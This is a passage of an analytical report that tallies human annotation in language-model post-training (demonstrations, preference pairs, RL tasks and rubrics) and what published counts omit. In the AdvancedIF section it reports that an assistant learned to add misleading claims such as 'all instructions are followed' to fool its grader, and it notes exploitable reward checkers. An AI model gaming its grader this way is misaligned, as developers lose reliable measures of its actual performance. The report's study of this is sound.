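| DeepSeek-R1 | 106,000 | prompt with safety-labeled responses | unclear |

Baichuan's figure of 100,000 could refer to human-written demonstrations or to quick labels attached to text from elsewhere, because the company doesn't identify who wrote the responses. It used human labelers "to annotate prompts gathered from various data sources", and they marked each prompt as helpful or harmless. A senior annotator checked a sample from each batch and rejected batches that weren't good enough.

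The InternLM2 team reported using 10 million examples for SFT, the same round number that Meta gave for Llama 3 a month later. Meta called its examples human-annotated, whereas the InternLM2 team says only that it screened its own for helpfulness and harmlessness.

InternLM2's 2.4 million preference pairs also outnumber the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta commissioned for Llama 2, but InternLM2 didn't necessarily have more human data. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* describes the data behind InternLM2's reward models as a mixture of human-annotated and AI-generated samples, without giving the proportions. The InternLM2 team also calls its pairs "binarized", which suggests that some of them started out as ratings or longer rankings.

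The team does report that during reinforcement learning, it had professional annotators compare responses from several stages of training. The comparisons took so long that each round of training used only the judgments that had already arrived. When the model began earning high scores for bad responses, the team could quickly fix each problem with 20 to 100 pairs of responses, so a pair's value to the developer can depend heavily on when it arrives and what it shows.

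### Why Qwen's total doubled

Alibaba's SFT total went from more than 500,000 examples for Qwen2 to over 1 million for Qwen2.5 five months later, though the later report also describes the same data as "millions" of examples. The additions it describes came mostly from automated methods. Models wrote instructions along with code to check the answers, translated instructions into less common languages, and wrote questions to fit existing long documents. Automatic graders then scored the responses, and Alibaba kept only those that every grader rated flawless. The set may still include human writing, but the increase isn't evidence that people wrote more.

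The 150,000 preference pairs for Qwen2.5 came from a similar process. The model answered new questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Alibaba paired answers that passed automatic checks with answers that failed, then used "both human and automated review processes" to make the pairs more reliable. Human reviewers were confirming choices that a program had already made, which is less work than comparing two responses from scratch.

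Alibaba also trained a separate reward model on pairs that people and automated systems labeled. The company doesn't give the size of this set, which probably contains most of the human judgments. The set includes the 150,000 pairs from the previous stage, so adding the two would count those pairs twice.

### What "high quality samples" means in Command A

Cohere trained the reward model for Command A in two steps, first on about 4 million samples that it called "lower quality" and then on about 350,000 "high quality samples". Cohere's description of the labels doesn't support treating the smaller set as human data and the larger one as synthetic.

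Each label in the smaller set was based on the strength of human preferences, the combined output of several models, or a fixed value. The fixed value was 0.999 for pairs in which Cohere was sure which response was better and 0.5 for pairs it was sure were tied. Cohere doesn't say how many samples had each kind of label, so the number with a human preference could be anything up to 350,000.

Cohere may have collected more than 350,000 human judgments. When the models' label for a pair disagreed with a human annotation, Cohere moved the pair to the larger set of 4 million "lower quality" samples, where reward models relabeled everything. That set therefore includes some pairs that people had judged, though their judgments no longer determined the labels.

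The word "sample" is also ambiguous, because Cohere packed several pairs into each training sample to save computing power. The 350,000 samples are probably individual pairs, since Cohere describes each as having its own label. If they are packed samples, the number of pairs is several times higher.

One annotator's work could also enter the data in several forms. To teach the model to follow instructions, Cohere generated prompts with a model, had the model answer each one twice, and asked annotators to rate both answers. If one answer was better but not perfect, the annotator improved it. If an annotator preferred answer A to answer B and then rewrote A, Cohere had two ratings, one rewritten answer for SFT, and up to three preference pairs (the rewrite over A, the rewrite over B, and A over B). It used these pairs for both the reward model and the assistant.

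For Command A's tool-use data, at least three annotators judged each preference, and several people reviewed every human-written SFT example. A single total for the model would combine these items with others that only one person had seen.

### Three kinds of labels in DeepSeek-R1

*Nature* published the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in September 2025. The paper's supplement describes the training data in unusual detail.

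DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, not by people. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two responses in each pair four times, in random order. DeepSeek averaged the results and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. The 66,000 pairs therefore represent 264,000 judgments by a model, not counting those about discarded pairs.

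For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-generated responses "annotated as 'safe' or 'unsafe' according to ...", but it doesn't identify the annotators. If they were people, this is one of the larger human safety datasets with a published count, more than twice the size of the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's base dataset from 2022. If a model applied the guidelines, the dataset contains no human annotations. DeepSeek had used a model for the helpfulness pairs, so the word "annotated" is weak evidence that people labeled the safety data.

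People clearly did work on the "cold start" data, a set of "thousands" of examples that taught the model to reason in a readable style. The process had four steps:

1. An earlier version of the model, trained without any SFT, generated several solutions to each problem. DeepSeek kept those with a correct answer and a readable format.
2. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
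3. A language model used these rewritten examples as a guide and rewrote the rest.
4. People checked all of the language model's output.

So "thousands" is roughly the number of examples that people either rewrote or checked. DeepSeek doesn't report how many they rewrote, but that number is smaller, possibly much smaller.

The largest figure, 804,745, is the number of SFT examples in a later stage. Mathematics and code make up 75% of them. DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones, using programs or DeepSeek-V3 to check them. About 200,000 examples cover other subjects, such as writing and translation, and include some of DeepSeek's older SFT data. A model added reasoning to some of these examples, and annotators then verified the outputs. These human checks could therefore cover at most about a quarter of the set.

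### Reports with no human count

DeepSeek gives much less detail about its 2026 models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it says it has stopped using conventional reward models, whose training "necessitates extensive human annotation". Instead, the model being trained also grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek says this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

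DeepSeek doesn't put a number on "minimal" or make clear what counts as an annotation, which could be a score, a comparison or a correction to the model's grading. It also doesn't explain who wrote the rubrics, and writing them may have taken more human effort than the annotations. "Minimal" is relative to conventional methods in general, and DeepSeek had already used a model to judge the helpfulness pairs for R1, so V4 didn't necessarily involve fewer human judgments than R1.

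Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an exact count of the problems in one reinforcement learning set, 3,995, but no exact count of human work. When an older model repeatedly failed to solve a problem intended for the first stage of training, annotators assessed the model's answers by hand. Alibaba doesn't say how many answers they assessed.

Some developers get human judgments indirectly. The South Korean company Motif Technologies built the SFT data for its 2026 model mainly from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets, plus other collected and synthetic data (*Motif 3* (2026)). *Motif 3* gives no count of human annotations, and any human work in the Nemotron data belongs in NVIDIA's totals. The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025) scored responses partly with reward models that others had trained.

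The next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), does include an exact number for the final stage of training, which teaches the model to follow a charter of values. This stage used 8,354 prompts from a public safety dataset. The team discarded the dataset's responses, and the model learned from its own answers instead. The number doesn't count human judgments, and it applies only to the smaller of the two released models, because the team skipped this stage for the larger one.

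### What closed developers disclose

Developers that keep their models' weights private usually name human annotators as a source of data but don't publish counts of their work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists data from labeling services and paid contractors among its sources. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentions data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Neither card gives the number of demonstrations or comparisons. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models the same month, but their card also omits these numbers and has no table like the one OpenAI published for InstructGPT.

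### What disclosure rules ask for

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring a count of human annotations. Developers of generative AI must publish a summary of the datasets they used, including those for fine-tuning. The summary must cover the number of data points, the types of labels, and whether the developer used synthetic data. But the number can be a general range, and developers don't have to separate labels made by people from labels made by models. A company with 2 million preference pairs could report "1 to 10 million" whether people had judged all of them or none.

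The European Commission published its template for summaries of training content in July 2025, under the EU's AI Act. The template covers every stage of training but doesn't require a separate count of human annotations. Developers give the amount of text only in broad ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens, and human annotations are far too small a share to affect which range they report. The prompts that people wrote for Llama 2's comparisons, about 45 million tokens, would be 0.00045% of 10 trillion.

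The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on what they disclose but has no legal force. Its first edition, in 2023, had seven indicators on data labor, covering the stages at which people worked on the data, who employed them, where they lived, their pay, their instructions, their legal protections and any outside partners. None covered how many annotations these people made, so a company could get full marks for data labor without publishing a count.

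## How many human-made tasks do reinforcement learning recipes report?

Ai2 used 29,946 prompts for reinforcement learning on Tülu 3, and NVIDIA describes about 350,000 tasks for Nemotron 3 Nano. People wrote few of these tasks specifically for reinforcement learning. Most came from existing mathematics and programming problems, from models, or from programs that combine ready-made parts. Developers also pay experts to write new tasks, but reports on that work rarely include the number bought.

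### From judging answers to writing tasks

A program computes a verifiable reward, so people supply a task and a way to check answers instead of judging each response. Tülu 3 received a reward of 10 for each answer that a program found correct and 0 for any other. The program grades every attempt, so a model can try one task thousands of times without more human work.

Recipes vary widely in how often they reuse each task. Ai2 allowed up to 400,000 attempts for its 70-billion-parameter model, or about 13 per prompt. Nemotron 3 Nano made 16 attempts each time a task came up, so one pass through the 93,244 tasks in its released training blend would produce about 1.49 million graded attempts. That is more than the 1.42 million comparisons Meta commissioned for Llama 2. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trained eight copies of a model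 for 66 hours each on only 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulator of apps such as Gmail and Venmo.

Similarly, a reward model trained on human comparisons can score many new responses. However, its scores become less reliable as the assistant changes, while a correct reference answer stays correct.

Tasks do stop being useful, though, because a common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success earns 1, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

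Developers discard tasks that have become too easy for the model. NVIDIA removed tasks that Nemotron 3 Nano already solved every time after SFT. For a specialist programming model that helped train Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA dropped every problem that an earlier version had solved in all eight attempts, which left about 3,500 problems. A task count can therefore fall because the model improved, even if people wrote as many tasks as before.

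### Where the tasks for Tülu 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano came from

Half of Tülu 3's 29,946 prompts are existing mathematics problems, with 7,473 from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 7,500 from MATH (competition problems). For the other 14,973, Ai2 took random instructions from its Tülu 2 training data and added requirements that a program can check. Ai2 needed only one checking function for each type of requirement.

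NVIDIA's tasks are more varied. The table lists the sizes that *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports for the seven subsets that also appear in the released blend.

| Subset | Tasks NVIDIA describes | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Science multiple choice | 135,000 | generated from reference documents |
| Skywork mathematics | 104,000 | existing problems |
| Instruction following | 46,000 | NVIDIA, using requirements from an existing benchmark |
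| Competitive programming | 22,000 | existing contest problems |
| DAPO mathematics | 17,000 | existing problems |
| Structured data (JSON) | 9,000 | generated by a model |
| Workplace assistant | 690 | adapted from an academic benchmark |

NVIDIA doesn't mention hiring anyone to write tasks for any of these subsets. It describes three more environments, which are settings where a model can act and receive a reward. They contain 12,000 model-generated questions about long documents, 3,000 multi-turn conversations with subtle instructions, and about 1,000 banking scenarios. It's unclear who wrote the conversations and scenarios.

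The seven subsets add up to about 334,000 tasks, but Xu and colleagues count 93,244 in the released blend. Removing the tasks that the model always solved probably explains part of the gap, and NVIDIA also fixed the proportion of each subject in training.

The released blend also lacked the text of its mathematics problems, so Xu and colleagues had to restore 22,056 prompts from the original datasets. If those are all of its mathematics problems, mathematics makes up 24% of the blend, compared with 36% of the 334,000.

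Xu and colleagues' 512-task test set gives a rough idea of the rest. It leaves out the workplace subset and contains 170 mathematics and programming problems, 203 science and JSON tasks, and 139 instruction-following tasks. If the test set reflects the blend, about a third of the tasks are ordinary mathematics or contest problems that people wrote, and models generated about 40%.

### One program, thousands of puzzles

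A task count can also be far larger than the number of items people made. Xu and colleagues trained on 161,213 puzzles from Enigmata, a public collection that includes Sudoku and Minesweeper. The puzzles belong to 35 families, each with its own rules for checking answers. A script generated the individual puzzles, so the human contribution is closer to 35 puzzle designs.

Mistakes in that small amount of human work can affect thousands of tasks. Xu and colleagues fixed faulty answer checkers in 13 families. The checker for magic squares had rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers. In another family, the model had to solve sliding-tile boards, but 3,070 of the 6,024 boards had no solution, so a model could earn about half of the available reward by always answering "no solution".

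Simulated workplaces have a similar structure. NVIDIA's workplace assistant has 690 tasks, which all share five databases and 26 software tools. Developers had to build the shared databases and tools only once, so the setup work per task falls as they add tasks. The assistant could fairly count as one environment or as 690 tasks.

### AdvancedIF and its rubrics

Many requests have no single correct answer that a program can check, so a developer can have a model grade responses against a rubric instead. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,645 conversations that Meta built for this kind of grading, to test how well models follow instructions. Experts working for Surge AI, a company that supplies human-made data to AI developers, wrote all the prompts and rubrics.

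| Part of AdvancedIF | Conversations | Average turns | Average criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single requests | 402 | 1.00 | 7.44 |
| Instructions carried over several turns | 736 | 7.69 | 6.08 |
| Instructions from the system prompt | 507 | 11.21 | 9.81 |

A system prompt contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. Multiplying the averages by the number of conversations gives about 12,400 criteria. The experts wrote more prompts than the total includes, because Meta kept only those on which a model's final response failed. Other people then reviewed each rubric several times.

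He and colleagues also list the sizes of earlier rubric-based tests.

| Test | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildIFEval | about 12,000 | people | models |
| FollowBench | 1,852 | people and models | models |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | people | people |
| ComplexBench | about 1,150 | people | people |
| InFoBench | 500 | people | people |
| MultiChallenge | 273 | people and models | people |

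The four sets with human-written rubrics have about 3,600 prompts between them, less than a third as many as WildIFEval.

These are all tests, so their sizes don't tell us how much rubric data developers train on. Meta did use separate human data for training, in three steps:

1. Surge's experts wrote "thousands" of rubrics, which Meta used to train a model to write more.
2. Annotators checked responses against rubrics, marking each criterion as met or not and explaining why. Meta used about 5,000 prompts for supervised training of a grading model and about 14,000 for reinforcement learning on it.
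3. Surge wrote the prompts for training the assistant itself, and the model from step 1 wrote their rubrics. He and colleagues don't give the number of prompts.

People therefore still judged individual responses, but they did so to train the grader. If those 19,000 prompts are all different and have as many criteria on average as the test's prompts, the annotators made roughly 144,000 yes-or-no judgments. That is more than the 121,428 choices behind HelpSteer3-Preference, though one person made several of these judgments while reading a single response.

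The resulting grader agreed with people about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini did without this training. Meta used it to raise Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. Early in the project, the assistant learned to add claims to its answers that could mislead the grader, such as "all instructions are followed". In response, Meta added the same two criteria to every rubric, one against such claims and one against unfinished answers. A total of the criteria in Meta's training data would include these two once for every prompt.

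### Surge AI's study of Nemotron 3.5 Super

The most detailed public test of expert-written tasks is *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, November 2026), a paper from Surge AI, which sells the tasks. Mehta and Chen trained NVIDIA's model separately on five of Surge's datasets. Each run used reinforcement learning alone, with no demonstrations, and changed only a small set of added weights. The gains below are in percentage points over the original model.

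| Dataset | What each task contains | Gains on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Real-World SWE | a requested change to real software, with hidden tests | SWE-bench Pro V2 +5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 +6.3, DeepSWE +4.7 |
| Complex Constraints | a request and a rubric | ComplexConstraints +8.2, AdvancedIF +7.7, IFBench +4.5, MultiChallenge +8.3 |
| Long-Horizon Tool Use | a request inside a simulated company, with a rubric of requirements and prohibitions | AutomationBench +12.7, HANDBOOK.md +12.8 |
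| Professional Chart Understanding | a chart, a question and an expert's answer | Chartography +11.2, ChartMuseum +6.5 |
| Enterprise Document Reasoning | a PDF, a question and a rubric | GDP.pdf +13.8 |

For the software tasks, the model earned a reward only if every hidden test passed. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol graded the other four datasets. For the constraint and document tasks, the reward was (c + 0.5a)/1.5, where c is the share of criteria met and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. With eight criteria, an answer that meets seven earns 0.58 and one that meets all eight earns 1. Meeting the final remaining criterion adds five times as much reward as meeting any earlier one, so a careless or impossible criterion would distort the reward by far more than its share of the rubric.

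Mehta and Chen compared each trained model with the original on the same tasks, using the same settings, and repeated three evaluations with similar results. They also searched for overlap between the training data and the benchmarks. Removing three near-duplicates from ComplexConstraints reduced the gain on that benchmark only from 8.2 to 7.1 points.

The average gain was 10.7 points on the five benchmarks that include material written by Surge and 6.9 points on the other seven. Mehta and Chen classify eight of the twelve as built by other groups, but one of those eight, AdvancedIF, uses prompts and rubrics from Surge's experts. One likely reason for the larger gains on Surge's material is that Surge's tests resemble its training tasks. The chart and document runs used the same grading instructions as Surge's own tests on those subjects.

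The gain on DeepSWE could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.7 to +9.8. The software run didn't improve the model on SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test (−0.5 points), and the chart run made almost no difference on Chartography when the model had no tools (+0.2). The run on PDF questions raised the AutomationBench score by 8.0 points, although its training included no office software. That model looked up the data it needed more often, but also broke at least one of a task's rules more often (40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%).

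### What the missing sizes hide

Mehta and Chen don't say how many tasks any of the five datasets contains, in either the main text or the appendix, so readers can't tell how many documents produced the 13.8-point gain. The appendix lists learning rates, time limits and penalties for long answers, but not the number of training steps or attempts per task.

Readers therefore can't work out the gain per task or how much expert work it took. They also can't tell whether the document run helped more than the software run because its tasks were better, because there were more of them, or because the model had more room to improve. NVIDIA gives a little more information about its programming specialist, whose score on a coding test rose by 2.4 points after training on about 3,500 problems.

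Even if the study reported the sizes of its task sets, it wouldn't show how much the experts contributed to the improvement. Mehta and Chen compared each trained model with the untrained original, not with a model trained on the same number of model-written tasks. Any reasonable set of tasks with reliable grading might have produced some of the improvement.

### How much work goes into one task

No source here reports how long it takes to write a task with a rubric, so we can't compare that time with WebGPT's 10 minutes per comparison. Word counts are a rough substitute. He and colleagues print one expert's rubric for a request about hiking trails, which has seven criteria in 93 words. They also print a prompt of about 160 words asking for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party. If both are typical, people write about 250 words per task.

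The three written justifications that NVIDIA kept for each HelpSteer3-Preference pair total 30 to 150 words. By that measure, a rubric task involves roughly two to eight times as much writing as a compared pair. This is a weak estimate from two examples, and it leaves out reading, review, the prompts that Meta rejected, and the messages that the experts had to write before the final request in longer conversations.

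The difference is even larger in how much human-made information reaches the model. When NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano*'s reward model, each compared pair supplied three numbers: a score from 1 to 5 for each response and a ranking from 1 to 6. An AdvancedIF task supplies a full request and an average of 7.6 criteria, and a developer can apply all of the criteria to every new attempt. A contest problem also counts as one task, though it may add no new human work.

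## What do the published counts leave out?

Published totals usually cover the data a developer trained on and leave out other human work, such as testing the finished models, taking screening tests, repeating other annotators' judgments and checking their work. Only Llama 2 and HelpSteer2 are documented in enough detail to estimate how much of this work there was.

### Evaluation and red-teaming

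Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2's reward models. It also had people compare Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version, with rival models. For each prompt, three people saw a response from each of two models and marked on a seven-point scale which was better. The judgment counts below are calculated from the prompt counts in *Llama 2*.

| Rival model | Single-turn prompts | Multi-turn prompts | Judgments |
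|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,917 | 2,256 | 12,519 |
| PaLM | 1,869 | 2,143 | 12,036 |
| Falcon | 1,917 | 1,960 | 11,631 |
| MPT | 1,917 | 1,293 | 9,630 |
| Vicuna | 1,917 | 1,390 | 9,921 |
| Total | 9,537 | 9,042 | 55,737 |

Meta had only a little over 4,000 different prompts and reused them for each rival model. But 55,737 judgments is a minimum, because Meta tested two sizes of Vicuna and repeated the ChatGPT comparison with different settings. If those extra tests used the same prompts, the total was about 78,000.

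A separate safety evaluation used 1,974 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5, which makes 5,922 scores per model. The paper discusses at least eight models, counting each size of Llama 2-Chat separately. If all eight answered every prompt, the safety evaluation adds 47,376 scores.

With the lower helpfulness figure, the two evaluations total about 103,000 judgments. That is 7% of the number of training comparisons, but about twice the number of rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. The total also leaves out the work of writing the prompts. To create the multi-turn prompts, annotators held conversations with ChatGPT or Llama 2-Chat, sometimes choosing the better of two replies at every turn.

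Some of these judgments were about the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which Meta didn't release with the other models because it hadn't had enough time for red-teaming. Raters compared this model with Falcon and the larger Vicuna. Those comparisons would have taken 21,552 judgments on the prompts in the table.

In red-teaming, people try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the problem. More than 350 people did this for Llama 2, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. After each conversation they labeled the type of risk and rated its severity on a five-point scale. Meta doesn't give the number of conversations. It used some of the data for further training, so its training totals could include part of this work.

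Meta does report how often the attacks worked. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, each person at first found 1.8 prompts per hour that produced a violation. After several rounds of fixes, the rate fell to 0.45, so the time per successful attack rose from about 33 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. A count of successful attacks alone would fall by 75% for the same hours of work.

### Several judgments, one label

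When several people judge the same pair, developers often publish only the combined result, so a vote of three to none and a vote of two to one both become "A is better". NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2, for example, had only combined scores. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, with help from the datasets' creators.

Annotators disagreed about the better response in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, compared with 39% of MultiPref pairs by the same measure. They strongly preferred opposite responses in 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs. The two datasets aren't fully comparable, because MultiPref's annotators compared responses directly, while Zhang and colleagues inferred HelpSteer2's preferences from separate ratings.

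Zhang and colleagues also had about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, more than the 10,681 in NVIDIA's release, because they included pairs that NVIDIA had dropped for high disagreement. Someone who downloads the original dataset sees less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

As with MultiPref, mistakes weren't the main cause of disagreement. In a sample of disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, response length played a part in 44% of cases, formatting in 32%, and errors in a response in 24%. A pair could have more than one cause. Adding annotators wouldn't settle whether a short answer is better than a long one, but it would show how many people prefer each.

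A reward model trained on combined labels can't learn which pairs annotators disagreed about. The overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues found with MultiPref also appeared with HelpSteer2. The average gap between the model's scores for two responses was almost as large when annotators had strong opposite preferences (1.34 points) as when they had agreed on a winner (1.57 points). For pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the gap was 0.86.

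Unclear instructions also cause disagreement, and two studies of test data reach different conclusions about how much. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers revised their guidelines after a pilot of about 50 samples and then had five people label each item. All five chose different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the paper treats as evidence that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time.

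*LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants for cars, reports a first round of 1,908 annotations, with disagreement in 696 of them. The team traced the disagreement mainly to ambiguous definitions. It excluded the affected samples, clarified the guidelines and ran a second round of 1,200.

### Discarded judgments

*LoCar* reports 2,412 individual annotations and a final set of 803 samples. The two rounds produced 3,108 annotations, and subtracting the 696 discarded ones leaves exactly 2,412. The total for "collected" annotations therefore seems to leave out the discarded ones. If so, people made almost four judgments for every published sample, although each sample needed only three.

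The losses were much larger for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report that NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, excluded about half of all annotations. The released dataset is based on three people's ratings of each of 21,362 responses, or 64,086 sets of five scores. Annotators must therefore have produced about 128,000 sets, or 640,000 scores. NVIDIA published five scores per response, so annotators produced about six scores for every one published.

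The steps that NVIDIA describes in detail account for less than half of this loss. Three people rated each sample, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. Samples averaged 3.41 annotators, so about a fifth needed the extra two. NVIDIA then kept the three closest sets of ratings and dropped about 10% of samples because the annotators still disagreed too much. Together these steps would remove only about 21% of the annotations. Most of the remaining loss probably came from Scale AI removing the work of annotators it no longer trusted or who often disagreed with others.

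Discarding judgments also makes the remaining annotators look more consistent. NVIDIA measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For helpfulness it rose as follows:

- 0.465 in the initial collection;
- 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three closest ratings;
- 0.791 after it dropped the samples with large disagreements.

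The last increase came entirely from removing samples, and part of the previous one came from removing outlying ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports an even higher kappa of 0.890, but NVIDIA had again removed outlying judgments and disputed pairs before measuring it.

Developers that buy data privately may discard even more. Lambert says a typical contract has six weekly deliveries, with the first weeks used mainly to calibrate the work. He expects developers to throw out a larger share of these early batches, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of preference data never reaches a final model. He has experience with the process, but this is an estimate rather than a measurement. A published total would include the unused batches only if the developer counted deliveries rather than training data.

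### Screening and review

People also do unpublished work before their first annotation. Candidates for Llama 2 had to pass four tests:

1. a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style;
2. 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers;
3. 31 questions in which they graded and ranked answers, with more than 26 matching the preferences of Meta's team;
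4. written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts.

Each person who passed had answered 73 questions in the second and third tests and written at least six responses in the fourth. Meta graded each response by hand. It doesn't report how many people passed or failed, but several hundred candidates would have written thousands of test responses, compared with the 27,540 demonstrations in the published set.

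Reviewing annotations can involve more decisions than making them. At least two people reviewed each HelpSteer2 annotation, in addition to automated checks. If one annotation means one person's ratings of one response, the 64,086 annotations that NVIDIA kept received at least 128,172 reviews. Reviewers didn't necessarily do more work than annotators, because a review may take less time than rating a response from scratch.

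### Equal counts, different work

The amount of text annotators read varies from one comparison to another, as Meta's statistics for Llama 2 and the public preference datasets show. The table gives the average number of tokens for each dataset.

| Dataset | New prompt and both responses | Including the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic harmlessness | 109 | 199 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 195 | 340 |
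| OpenAI summarization | 406 | 406 |
| WebGPT | 426 | 426 |
| Llama 2 | 500 | 1,033 |

A thousand comparisons for Llama 2 involve about 4.6 times as much new text as a thousand from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The ratio is 5.2 if annotators read the conversation from the beginning for each comparison. They may not have needed to, since someone who judges every turn has already seen the earlier messages.

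Checking references can take longer than reading. WebGPT's comparisons contain slightly less new text than Llama 2's, but each took about 10 minutes, or 167 hours for a thousand, because annotators also had to check references.

Annotations also require different skills, but each adds one to the count. NVIDIA filtered code out of HelpSteer2 because its annotators weren't programmers, and removed non-English prompts because it didn't expect the annotators to know other languages. It later hired people with software engineering experience to annotate the code in HelpSteer3-Preference. They had to consider whether the code followed accepted style and had enough comments, as well as whether it was helpful.

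A counted item can also contain a different kind of human work from the kind being counted. NVIDIA describes HelpSteer2 as preference data, but annotators at Scale AI wrote 5.9% of its responses, or about 1,260, which other annotators then rated. If these responses are as long as the dataset's average, they contain roughly 300,000 words, well over half as much human writing as all of InstructGPT's demonstrations.

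### Human data inherited from other models

A developer can benefit from people's work without collecting any of it. In Tülu 3's SFT data, models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote all the responses in the WildChat and persona sets. Those sets contain 384,919 examples, or 41% of the mix, by the sizes that Lambert and colleagues report, not counting the safety data for which GPT-4o wrote new responses. Both companies use human data in post-training, so some of the habits that Tülu 3 learned from their models probably began with human demonstrations and judgments, which Ai2's figures don't include.

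Tülu 3's preference data also depends on human judgments that other companies collected. GPT-4o scored responses from models including Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on human comparisons.

The human data behind GPT-4o and Claude is private, so nobody outside those companies can follow this chain to its source. NVIDIA's public datasets make a longer chain visible:

1. Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations. Anthropic's workers wrote messages to a model and chose between its replies.
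2. NVIDIA trained a 22-billion-parameter model on conversations from both datasets. That model wrote the assistant's earlier replies in HelpSteer2's multi-turn prompts, which make up about 29% of the dataset, or 3,100 prompts.
3. Annotators rated the final responses, and NVIDIA used their ratings to train the reward model for Nemotron-4 340B.
4. Nemotron-4 340B wrote some of the responses that people compared for HelpSteer3-Preference.
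5. NVIDIA used those comparisons to help train the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano.

HelpSteer3-Preference's 40,476 pairs cover only the human judgments in step 4. The earlier work had some influence on Nano, but adding all of it to Nano's total would be wrong because its effect becomes less direct at each step. There is no accepted way to measure how much remains.

Adding inherited data would also cause double counting. If ten developers train on GPT-4o's responses and each adds OpenAI's human data to its own total, the same work is counted eleven times, including once by OpenAI. It makes more sense to name the model that wrote or judged the data and leave its human data out of the total. A recipe with no human annotations of its own doesn't show that a capable assistant can be built without them.

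### Which counts are too low and which are too high

Other reporting choices make the amount of human work look larger than it was. The table sorts the main cases by how they affect an item count as a measure of human work.

| What happens | Effect on the count | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation is left out | too low | about 103,000 judgments for Llama 2 |
| Several judgments become one label | too low | three per published score in HelpSteer2 |
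| Discarded annotations are left out | too low | about half of those for HelpSteer2 |
| Screening and review are left out | too low | at least two reviews per HelpSteer2 annotation |
| Another model's human data is left out | too low | size unknown for Tülu 3 |
| One template becomes several examples | too high | few-shot prompts for InstructGPT |
| Copies count as new examples | too high | 24 handwritten examples became 240 in Tülu 3 |
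| Several recipes count the same public data | too high when added together | 7,132 OpenAssistant examples in four recipes |

Differences in effort can distort a comparison in either direction, and so can discarded data. Meta's percentages for Llama 3 probably exclude the weak preferences that it didn't train on, but a developer that counts everything it buys would include them. Meta also held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly Llama 2 batch to test its reward models. If the published total includes these, it accurately reflects the human work but overstates the training data by about 14,000 comparisons, or 1%.

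No single correction works for all of these totals. Adding the evaluations raises Llama 2's count by about 7%, while HelpSteer2's annotators produced six times as many scores as NVIDIA published. In these examples, the repeated items are mostly in SFT data and the missing judgments are mostly in preference data, so comparing a developer's counts of demonstrations and preference labels can overstate the demonstrations' share of the human work.

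## Do the counts show growth in human data volume?

Published counts of human data rise steeply from 2022 to April 2024, when Meta reported over 10 million examples for Llama 3. Counts for later models are much smaller or missing. Developers may be using less human data or only disclosing less about it, and the counts alone don't show which.

| Model or project | Date | Demonstrations | Comparisons or ratings | One preference item is | Kind of figure |
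|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization | 2020 | 123,169, by Reddit users | 64,832 | a choice between two | total |
| WebGPT | 2021 | 6,209 | 21,548 | a choice between two | total |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 12,725 | 33,207 | a ranking of four to nine | total for training |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | none reported | about 162,000 | a choice between two | total |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | a choice between two | total |
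| Llama 3 | April 2024 | part of "over 10M" | part of "over 10M" | undefined | combined minimum |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | about 10,000 | 10,681 | a pair of rated responses | total |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | missing | percentages by subject | one turn | share |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | 116,872, nearly all reused | none | no items | total |
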